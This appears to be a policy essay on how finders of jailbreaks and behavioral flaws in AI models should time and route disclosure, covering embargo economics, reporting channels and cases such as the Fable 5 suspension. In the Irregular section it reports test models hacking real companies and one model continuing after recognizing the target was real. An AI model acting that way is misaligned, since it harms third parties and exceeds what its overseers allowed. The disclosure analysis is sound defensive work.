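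Even good records would not isolate the effect of publicity, because finders choose which flaws to publish. An experiment could avoid this problem. Suppose researchers find many mild behavioral flaws, such as a tendency to invent references. They send the developer a full report of each flaw on the day they confirm it, and toss a coin to decide whether to tell the public that day or 30 days later. The developer gets the same information either way, so a consistent difference between the two sets of flaws in how many it fixes during those 30 days would be due to publicity.

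If developers fixed half of the privately reported flaws within a month and 70% of the publicly reported ones, such an experiment would need about 90 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would also be wrong to delay warnings about serious harm in order to randomize them, so the experiment could cover only minor flaws, which developers might treat very differently from a scandal.

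Someone could run a smaller test now by repeating McDonald and Bar Or's measurements on the services of companies that had refused to act or hadn't replied when the researchers went public on November 7, 2025. McDonald and Bar Or measured the leak in every model before any company had responded to their report, and they have published their code. If most of those services still leak as badly as before, publication didn't get the companies to fix the problem. If most have improved, the tester could ask the companies' engineers when and why they made the change, since some companies group pieces of an answer together for reasons unrelated to privacy.

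## Setting the length of the embargo

A finder who agrees to wait must decide how long. A long embargo gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves and gives the developer less reason to hurry. A short one may not leave enough time to build a fix. Economists have studied this trade-off for software, and the standard model comes from *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008).

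### The model of Arora, Telang and Xu

On day 0, a well-meaning finder reports a flaw to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator chooses T, the number of days it will wait before publishing the flaw. The vendor then chooses τ (tau), the day it will release a patch. Working faster costs more, so the vendor's cost C(τ) falls as τ rises.

Attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. F(s) is the probability that they have found it by day s. The function l(x) is the loss to users if attackers can use the flaw for x days before the patch arrives. The expected loss L depends on whether the patch comes before or after the deadline:

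If τ ≤ T: L = ∫₀^τ l(τ − s) dF(s)

If τ > T: L = ∫₀^T l(τ − s) dF(s) + [1 − F(T)] × l(τ − T)

In the first case, users lose something only if attackers find the flaw before the patch. The integral sums the loss for each possible day of rediscovery, weighted by the probability of that day. The second case has an extra term for the possibility, with probability 1 − F(T), that attackers haven't found the flaw by day T. They then learn of it from the publication and can use it until the patch arrives on day τ.

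The vendor bears only a share λ (lambda) of this loss, for instance when customers leave. It chooses τ to minimize C(τ) + λL, while the total cost to society is C(τ) + L. Because λ is normally less than 1, the vendor gives too little weight to its users' losses and patches later than would be best for society.

Publishing a flaw can lead the vendor to release a patch sooner. Suppose a flaw costs $100,000 for each day that attackers can use it, and the vendor bears a tenth of that. On day 40 the flaw is still secret, there is a 20% chance that attackers have found it, and waiting one more day to release the patch would save the vendor $5,000 in overtime. The expected cost of that day is $20,000, but the vendor's share is only $2,000, so it waits. If the flaw were public, attackers would certainly know about it, and the vendor's share would rise to $10,000, so it would release the patch.

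### Why neither extreme is usually best

A deadline can put the same pressure on the vendor as immediate disclosure, without exposing users. Suppose a vendor would take 30 days to patch a public flaw, because from day 30 on, each further day of exposure would cost it more than the delay would save. If the coordinator keeps the flaw secret but sets a 30-day deadline, the vendor faces the same choice on day 30, so it will have the patch ready by then. Users get the patch just as early, and attackers who haven't found the flaw on their own never get to use it.

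If losses build up at a steady daily rate, the vendor believes the deadline, and users can do nothing to protect themselves, then immediate disclosure is never better than a deadline equal to the time the vendor would take to fix the behavior under full publicity.

Permanent secrecy has the opposite weakness because it lets the vendor wait too long. The vendor in the example would keep paying $2,000 a day to save $5,000 until the risk of rediscovery rose or the savings shrank. Secrecy works well only if attackers are very unlikely to find the flaw, or if the vendor bears nearly all of its users' losses. As Landolt and colleagues summarize the result, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to patch but short enough to give it a reason to.

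Arora, Telang and Xu also found that the patch and the deadline sometimes fall on the same day. This fits the Zero Day Initiative's records, in which the typical fix arrived shortly before the 120-day limit. There could be other explanations for that timing.

In an extension of the model where the vendor chooses the quality of the patch as well as its release date, a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch. A developer that asks for another month to improve its fix should therefore be able to explain how it would use the time.

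### How self-protection shortens the embargo

In another extension, some users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, for example by switching off the affected feature, so the best embargo is shorter. Krazit reports that many websites went offline as a precaution when the PHP flaws were about to become public in October 2026. Their owners could do this only because they knew a disclosure was coming.

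On a day when the flaw is secret, there is a probability F that attackers know about it, and if they do, they can harm every user. On a day when it is public, attackers are certain to know, but they can harm only the users who can't protect themselves. If w is the share who can, then secrecy prevents more harm only while F is smaller than 1 − w, leaving aside any effect on the speed of the fix. For example, secrecy is better until the chance that attackers know reaches 80% if a fifth of users can protect themselves, but only until it reaches 25% if three-quarters can.

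For a behavioral flaw, F is effectively 1 from the start, because the harm doesn't depend on an attacker finding anything. Secrecy therefore does more harm than publication if even a few users could act on a warning, unless publication makes the behavior more harmful or more common.

Arora, Telang and Xu found that self-protection can leave society worse off overall, because users who can protect themselves make things worse for those who can't. For example, when many users are safe, the vendor may lose less from each day of delay and feel less pressure to finish the patch. A warning that helps confident users of a chatbot could in principle leave vulnerable ones waiting longer for a fix.

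But the model keeps λ, the vendor's share of the loss, constant before and after publication, which seems wrong for many flaws in AI models. A user whose chatbot has been encouraging a bad decision may not realize the chatbot was at fault. The developer bears almost none of that loss until someone explains the harm publicly, and then λ may jump.

For jailbreaks, λ may be low even after publication, because the victim of an attack planned with a chatbot's help may never have been a customer whose business the developer could lose. The model would then predict slow fixes, and xAI's silence about Barton-Cooper's report is consistent with that. Governments can raise λ. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company lost sales every day it went without a fix.

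### When a deadline does not produce the patch

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007) came to a different conclusion about deadlines in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*. They also looked for the disclosure policy with the lowest total loss, and found that with a single vendor the best policy always leads to a patch, though not because of the threat of publication. In some cases, ensuring a patch meant giving the vendor no time limit.

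The two models differ in what the vendor may decide. In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, the vendor always releases a patch eventually and chooses only the date. Cavusoglu and colleagues also let it decide not to patch. A deadline that the vendor can't meet may then lead it to abandon the patch, because by the time the patch would be ready, attackers would have had the flaw for weeks and many users would have found other protection, making the work no longer worth the cost.

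AI developers can choose to do nothing, as several companies did when they made no change after the Whisper Leak report. Giving them unlimited time may not have helped, because a company that never answers isn't short of time. The result applies better to developers who reply, describe a plan and say honestly that they need longer.

Cavusoglu and colleagues also considered flaws that several vendors share. They found that even the best policy can't guarantee that every vendor will patch. When every vendor does patch under that policy, the best common deadline lies between the deadlines that would suit the vendors individually. A finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models therefore shouldn't simply wait for the slowest company.

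### A worked example

The following illustrative example assumes that harm is proportional to the number of days users are exposed, and that the developer fixes the flaw 30 days after immediate disclosure. Under an embargo with a distant deadline, the fix takes 65 days. The extra 35 days is roughly how much instant disclosure sped up patches in the software data of Arora, Krishnan and colleagues.

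Take first a flaw that needs an attacker, such as a jailbreak, and suppose that users can't protect themselves. Immediate disclosure exposes them for all 30 days. Under the embargo, they are exposed only from the day an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the daily rate of rediscovery is r, the chance that someone has found the flaw by day s is 1 − e^(−rs). Adding up that chance over 65 days gives the expected exposure:

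65 − (1 − e^(−65r)) / r days

The last column of the table shows what happens if the finder sets a 30-day deadline and the developer meets it, as the model predicts it would.

| Daily rediscovery rate, r | Chance of rediscovery within 65 days | Exposure if published at once | Expected exposure, fix on day 65 | Expected exposure, 30-day deadline met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00016 (RAND's yearly figure) | 1% | 30 days | 0.34 days | 0.07 days |
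| 0.0046 (Android's first month) | 26% | 30 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| 0.01 | 48% | 30 days | 17 days | 4 days |
| 0.0215 | 75% | 30 days | 30 days | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 96% | 30 days | 46 days | 14 days |

The 65-day embargo is worse than immediate disclosure only when r exceeds about 0.0215, which means a 75% chance of rediscovery within the 65 days. That is well above both software estimates. A 30-day deadline does better than both alternatives at every rate in the table, so a finder who worries about rediscovery has more reason to shorten the embargo than to abandon it.

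The break-even chance of rediscovery depends only on how many times longer the private fix takes than the public one. If it takes three times as long, an embargo is worse than publishing once the chance of rediscovery during the embargo passes 58%, and if it takes ten times as long, the threshold is about 19%. For an attacker-dependent flaw, a slow developer can therefore be as good a reason to end an embargo as a flaw that is easy to find.

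The example understates the case for the embargo in two ways. It treats a single rediscovery as if every attacker had learned of the flaw, although one attacker usually does less damage than thousands. It also assumes that publicity speeds up the fix, which the AI cases with known dates don't show. If the fix took 65 days either way, the embargo would be the better choice at any rediscovery rate.

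The constant rate is also too simple, because events during the embargo can make rediscovery much more likely. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes fixing a flaw in open-source web software. Probes for exactly that bug appeared in Madhavapeddy's server logs minutes after the proposed fix became visible, and Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough description. A hosted model's developer can add a filter without showing how it works, but a finder who hints at the method on social media could similarly help others rediscover the behavior.

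The PHP embargo also suggests a higher rediscovery rate for software bugs that AI systems can find. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* states that Wiz discovered both PHP flaws independently, which makes it more likely that this was rediscovery rather than others checking one find. Still, a single famous case can't establish a rate, and people hear far less about flaws that stayed secret until they were patched.

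A behavioral flaw might also take 65 days to fix under an embargo and 30 days if the finder publishes at once. Under the embargo, users would be exposed for all 65 days, whether or not attackers knew about the flaw. If immediate publication led a fifth of users to avoid the harm, exposure would fall to 80% of 30 days, or 24 days. The embargo would then be better only if publication raised the daily harm to the remaining users by a factor of more than 2.7, for example because the news led many people to seek out the behavior.

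Publication would reduce exposure even if it didn't speed up the fix. If a fifth of users heeded the warning, exposure would fall from 65 days to 52 for a fix that took 65 days either way, and from 30 to 24 for one that took 30. Unless publication raised daily harm, an embargo would do less harm than publication only if the developer finished the fix in less than 80% of the time it would take in public.

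### When no fix exists

If nobody can fix the flaw, a deadline can't speed up a repair. If the flaw does harm only when an attacker uses it, secrecy only delays attackers from getting it. At a constant rediscovery rate of r per day, the average delay is 1/r days, which is 100 days at a rate of 0.01 and about 17 years at RAND's rate. A delay of 17 years is well worth having, and even 100 days may be if someone can use them to build other defenses.

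The comparison between F and 1 − w still applies. If no one outside the developer can do anything with the details, publishing them is never worthwhile. If some people can, publishing becomes worthwhile once attackers probably know the details anyway. For a hosted model, the finder may be able to publish after the developer withdraws the last affected version, provided the method doesn't also work on its successor. A model whose weights are public can't be fully withdrawn, so that condition is never met.

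When a behavioral flaw has no fix, an embargo delays the warning to users without leading to a repair. If a fifth of users would avoid the harm after a warning, a year's embargo adds as much harm as exposing every user for 73 days.

Rescorla, whose work Landolt and colleagues review, went further, finding no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities substantially improves software and questioning whether fixing individual flaws helps much. If a product has very many similar flaws, an attacker who loses one can use another. This may be true of jailbreaks, which would reduce the benefit of fixing any one of them and weaken the case for giving attackers a working prompt in order to get it fixed. Warnings that users can act on would still be as useful.

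### The deadlines in use

The established deadlines come from software. CERT/CC settled on 45 days in 2000 because it thought this was already tough for a large organization and a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. Google's Project Zero chose 90 days to match what the industry could manage, and Landolt and colleagues call 90 days the industry norm.

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from independent researchers, gives vendors 120 days. Its parent company, Trend Micro, sells filters that can protect its customers before the vendor has a patch. A long embargo is therefore less dangerous for those customers than for everyone else, which may make it easier for the program to accept one.

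Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies only to flaws that its AI finds in other people's software. It gives vendors 90 days for flaws reported before January 1, 2027. For reports made from that date, the deadline drops to 30 days for flaws rated critical or high and 45 days for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims for 7 days.

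Anthropic does not explain each number, but says it is building tools that find vulnerabilities faster and more cheaply. In the model, F rises if attackers also have such tools, which favors a shorter embargo. The tools can also lower C, because Anthropic includes a suggested patch when it can.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers vulnerabilities in other companies' software and open-source projects, commits to no strict timeline. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent to publish, but it may publish without consent in certain cases, including when attackers are exploiting the flaw or when the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently. A vendor that keeps responding and appears to be working on a fix might therefore keep the flaw secret for a long time.

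*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed in October 2026, based on its experience with PHP, for handling critical flaws in widely used software. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix. Organizations that need time to prepare then get an early warning, followed by governments and later a wider circle of companies. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

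The length of the embargo depends on how long this preparation takes. The PHP response took two months. The people involved would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it or work on the fix stalled. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and researchers how long the embargo should be.

| Policy | Normal wait before publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Written for software |
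| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Software |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Software |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | Software that Anthropic tests |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 | Software that Anthropic tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No fixed limit | Other organizations' software |
| OpenAI's plan of October 2026 | No fixed limit | Critical flaws in widely used software |
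| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | No more than 60 days | AI systems, including universal jailbreaks |
| Transluce, behavioral flaws | Case by case | AI systems |

Only Transluce's policy sets a number of days specifically for flaws in AI models. The number is 60, and Transluce gives no reason for choosing it. Transluce will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may give no notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or doesn't promise them safe harbor, meaning protection from lawsuits or account bans.

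AI companies' policies for flaws in their own products are less helpful on jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with their answers, and directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address. OpenAI's policy on assigning ID numbers to its vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behavior, and encourages people to report them through dedicated channels. A researcher who finds a jailbreak therefore can't assume that the company's timetable for ordinary security flaws applies.

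Finders may miss even the deadlines they publish. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of the software flaws its models had found, nearly three weeks after the record went online. Anthropic had not yet disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit, and another 168 would reach it within a month. There can be good reasons to hold such findings back, especially when maintainers are overwhelmed. But each missed date gives the next vendor less reason to believe that a finder will publish on time. A finder should therefore choose a deadline they will be willing to keep. For a dangerous jailbreak, that deadline should be for announcing the flaw rather than releasing the prompt.

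### Choosing a number for a model flaw

For a jailbreak of a hosted model, the best starting point for the embargo is the time a determined developer would need to fix it. Publishing sooner wouldn't help ordinary users, because they can't protect themselves against someone else's misuse. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 took a little over two weeks, and OpenAI widened an existing filter within five days of Dropbox's report.

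Thirty days is a reasonable default for a jailbreak that a filter can block, and 90 is probably too long if the filter runs on the developer's own servers. Some repairs need more engineering. After the Whisper Leak report, OpenAI took somewhere between 32 and 91 days to change how it sent answers, so Transluce's 60 days would have been fairer than 30 in that case.

A researcher can change the length of the embargo as they learn more. If the method took only an afternoon to find, someone else is likely to find it too, and the embargo should be shorter. If the developer finds in its records that someone has already used the method, Anthropic's 7-day deadline for exploited software flaws is a better guide than 30 days. Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator if a software maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, and a researcher reporting to an AI company could do the same.

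After a software patch, Anthropic normally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install the patch. That second wait has little purpose for a hosted model once the fix has reached every service that runs it.

Behavioral flaws should have no embargo by default. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before the outside assessors it works with publish them. This is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but not when it would mainly warn users.

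## Choosing whom to tell

Every organization that learns of a flaw during an embargo may help fix it, but may also leak it. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw before the fix is ready, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five organizations and about a third with 20. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of recipient leaks. But the PHP flaws did leak a day before the planned patch, after many companies had learned of them.

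Anyone who is told about a dangerous jailbreak could leak it, so a finder should tell only organizations that can do something useful with the information. The finder can also give some recipients less detail than others. The company that has to build a filter needs the working prompt, but a government may only need to know which model has the flaw, what the jailbreak unlocks and when the finder reported it. Leaks matter much less for behavioral flaws, so the finder can tell anyone who might help.

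### What each recipient can do

Someone who finds a jailbreak of a hosted model should nearly always tell the developer first, because only the developer can change the model on its servers. The developer is also unlikely to leak the method, since a leak would hurt its own product. The greater risk is that the report never reaches anyone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they had to contact people they knew on the right teams to get attention for their findings, and most researchers have no such contacts.

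A finder can't always tell which company has to act. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can use Anthropic's Claude through its website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. A finder should add the version, how they reached the model and where they were at the time, since local laws may apply. A company that hosts another company's model may need a separate report. For example, OpenAI's first filter for the training data flaw didn't protect the copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud.

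If the same method works on other developers' models, they need to know, since one company's fix doesn't protect the rest. A competitor has little reason to leak a jailbreak that works on its own model, but it might be tempted to publicize one that works only on a rival's. The finder can limit this risk by telling only companies whose models are known to have the flaw.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the right contacts, notify all the companies at once and set one date for publication. Its report is also harder to ignore than a stranger's email. But using a coordinator means more people will know about the behavior. The coordinator has long experience of keeping secrets, but it will also share the report with other companies, so the finder should ask which ones it plans to tell.

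Incident databases exist to make problems public, so sending them a report is a form of publication. The AI Incident Database, for example, is open to the public, though its editors review each report. This makes a database a bad place for a jailbreak under embargo. It is a good place to report a behavioral flaw because it keeps a record that outlasts the news coverage and lets researchers count similar cases, although it can't repair anything.

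Databases often record an event only after it is widely known. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated entry about break-ins that Anthropic had already announced. It makes the event easier to find later, but it gave nobody an early warning.

A government can do things no other recipient can, such as ordering a company to act or warning hospitals and power companies. But the finder can't control what officials do with the report, and they may share it widely, overreact or do nothing. Some governments also keep software flaws secret so their own agencies can exploit them, and an agency that spies on people's communications could have used Whisper Leak. Telling a government therefore makes most sense when the danger is serious and the developer hasn't responded, or when people need protection before a fix is possible.

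### Which reporting channels exist

Many AI companies have no channel for reports. Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from market lists covering nine kinds of AI product. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and a standard file that websites use to publish security contacts. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies, or 36%. The other 64% had a reporting channel, whereas earlier research had found bug bounty programs at 72% of Fortune 100 companies.

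Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Where policies addressed AI flaws, they were much more likely to cover problems that resemble ordinary security holes:

| Type of flaw | Share of policies that put it in scope |
|---|---:|
| Violations of ordinary security goals | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 80% |
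| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones, mostly companies that build models, state which AI reports they accept. Another 115, mostly makers of AI apps, have a policy but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Since 96 have no channel, only about seven can have a policy that excludes AI reports. A finder is therefore much more likely to encounter a policy that doesn't mention AI than one that excludes it.

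These percentages count a small data company the same as OpenAI, so they don't show how likely a typical user is to have somewhere to send a report. But even among leading developers, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Meta, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude them.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the best-known reporting systems in more detail. Three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations.

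| Reporting system | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty program | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No | 6–9 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 13 |
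| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | Yes | 15 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | No | Yes | 9 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | All types | Yes | No | 7 |
| AIAAIC, a public register | All types | No | No | 9 |
| OECD's incident monitor | All types | No | Yes | 7 |

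The developers' four forms cover only their own products, and three of them accept only vulnerabilities. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's system, but only about vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a behavioral flaw, such as flattery that feeds a delusion, can use OpenAI's content form if the model is OpenAI's. Otherwise, most of their options are public databases. Many of these flaws have no established private reporting route, which is another reason to publish them without an embargo.

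"Coordinates with others" also means less than it appears to. Longpre and colleagues note that recipients do not share reports with other groups by default, so the finder usually has to contact each company themselves. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer had heard of coordinators like CERT/CC.

### Proposals for sending one report to everyone

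Longpre and Appel proposed three changes in 2025. The first is a standard report that any developer could use, with shared rules for how researchers should test. The report would include the system and version, the policy the behavior violates and how often it occurs. Second, developers would run programs modeled on bug bounties but open to every kind of flaw, with legal protection for the people who find them. Third, a coordination center would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on a flawed model.

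FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, implements the first of these ideas and part of the third. It takes the reporter through eight steps. The reporter's answers in the first step classify the problem and determine which questions appear later. Between 17 and 30 fields may appear, but only six are compulsory.

FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that computers can also read. The reporter can download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing, or they can have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. One of these routes leads into CERT/CC's existing process, where a coordinator can take over.

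The form is a compromise between reporters, who wanted it short, and recipients, who wanted enough detail to decide quickly which reports mattered. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Security researchers also tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. These tests can improve the form, but they can't establish whether developers will fix flaws sooner because of it.

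Sending one report to everyone at once suits behavioral flaws better than dangerous jailbreaks. Some of FLARE-AI's possible recipients are databases whose purpose is to publish, so a finder under embargo should leave them out until the embargo ends. For a jailbreak, FLARE-AI is more useful for reaching several developers on the same day.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would do more than deliver reports. It would have four functions:

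- **Taking in reports.** It would accept jailbreaks all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
- **Grading them.** It would rate every jailbreak on one published scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
- **Coordinating the fix.** It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share defenses, for example by hosting examples they could all use to train filters.
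- **Paying and publishing.** After the embargo, it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by developers, and release figures on how quickly each developer fixes jailbreaks.

The grading function would help finders most when a developer replies but dismisses the danger. Gleave has run into such disputes at FAR.AI, and adds that developers decide alone when to update their safeguards. An outside grade would give the public and regulators an independent assessment as well as the two conflicting opinions, though it wouldn't force the developer to act.

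One objection is cost, since checking whether a chemical weapon recipe would work requires a chemist with the right background and a secure place to keep the answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers fund the bounties, which saves public money but gives the companies some power over the organization that is supposed to grade them. Fixing contributions several years in advance would reduce that power, because no company could stop paying after a bad grade.

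The clearinghouse might also receive more reports than it could handle. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If each combination counted as a separate report, the reviewers would soon fall behind, like the software maintainers who can't keep up with AI-found bugs. The reviewers would have to group similar jailbreaks and test whether one filter could block the whole group.

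The clearinghouse would also create a new leak risk, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place. A thief who broke in would get far more than from any single developer's inbox. Identity checks would help keep out people who only want to learn what others have found, but they would deter researchers who need to stay anonymous.

The most serious obstacle is that developers may not want to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a record of known dangers could help someone prove negligence in court, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. They also accept that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage. A clearinghouse could still tell the public how long it has waited for a company to answer, but it couldn't change that company's model.

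There is some evidence that developers will cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to share safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. How much they use it for jailbreaks isn't public. If the agreement works well, a clearinghouse could add outside finders and public figures to it. If the companies hardly use it, they probably lack the will to share, and a new organization wouldn't solve that.

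### How the Irregular breaches came out

Irregular, a security firm, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In spring 2026, some models it was testing broke into real companies' systems. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Irregular is a second-party evaluator, and the main fault was in its test setup. The case is still useful because several developers had to deal with the same problem at once, and no coordinator set a common date.

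| Developer | How it learned | When it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | From Irregular | Late July | First week of August |
| Google | From Irregular | Late July | September 18 |

Anthropic found its own incidents, although news reports have described Irregular as telling all four developers. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company started checking after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that made up three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it told Irregular and began contacting the three organizations whose systems its models had entered. The two it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

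On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that a model had exploited a real website because the site happened to share its name with the fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Google's three incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed them only after a story in The Wall Street Journal. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had known about the incidents since the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure.

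The announcements were spread over 50 days. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that this changed how people understood the events. One badly configured test sounded like four companies losing control of four models, so a problem with managing a supplier seemed to be about how capable the models have become.

The separate announcements partly revealed the shared cause. Anthropic named Irregular in its first post, and OpenAI mentioned related incidents at other companies. By August 7, Irregular was calling the three cases then public "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). But the public couldn't tell how many companies the problem had affected. Irregular wouldn't say whether there were others, and Google's involvement did not become public for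 another six weeks.

In mid-August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google hadn't yet commented. The account gave no total number of incidents. A testing firm depends on its customers for work, so it is badly placed to reveal what one of them wants to keep quiet. A coordinator with no commercial ties could at least have announced that four developers were involved, without naming the fourth.

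Separate incidents can also share a cause. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario and said the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic said each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

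Woodward's distinction matters because the mistaken internet connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not what they did there. One of Anthropic's models recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on, while a newer one stopped. Another uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. A joint report by the four developers could have covered the common cause and these differences in behavior.

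Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents, and a common publication date might have made it wait for the others. Secrecy had little benefit by then, because Irregular had fixed the configuration before the first announcement and publication couldn't have helped an attacker repeat the break-ins. In a case like this, the finder should first tell the organizations whose systems were entered, because they may need to change passwords or check for damage. A day or two is then enough for the developers to agree on one statement, and any developer that is ready should be free to publish if the others delay.

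### Who told whom about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after Amazon's researchers got around the model's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that Jassy warned the White House on Thursday, two days after the release.

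Accounts of the next day differ. According to the account NDTV relays, senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official similarly describes hours of unsuccessful talks early on Friday. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The source said the caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Both accounts could be true if the talks came before the ultimatum.

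Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, Fortune (2026) reports, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

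The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Officials told the company that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the risk minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

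It is still unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government. Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share details of such discussions. It invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it could easily have reached the right people there. If Amazon went to Anthropic first and was refused, it was reasonable to take a serious concern to the government, but Anthropic would have had two days at most to respond. If Amazon went to the government first, officials were deciding what to do about the flaw before Anthropic, the only company that could fix it, had a chance to start.

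Telling the government produced a fast response, but every customer lost the model for more than two weeks, including people using it for harmless work. The jailbreak's existence became international news within a day, although the method stayed private. A finder who goes to officials can expect to lose control of both the remedy and the publicity.

Finders can still improve the officials' decision by sending better evidence. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get from another model. Finders can test this before reporting by trying the same tasks on other public models without a jailbreak, and include the results in the report. They can also tell officials when they notified the developer and what the developer replied.

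The episode also led Anthropic to open a better reporting channel, a program for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use it without signing an NDA and that finders remain free to warn other affected companies. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also published a scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remains much more closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk.

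### What developers must tell the authorities

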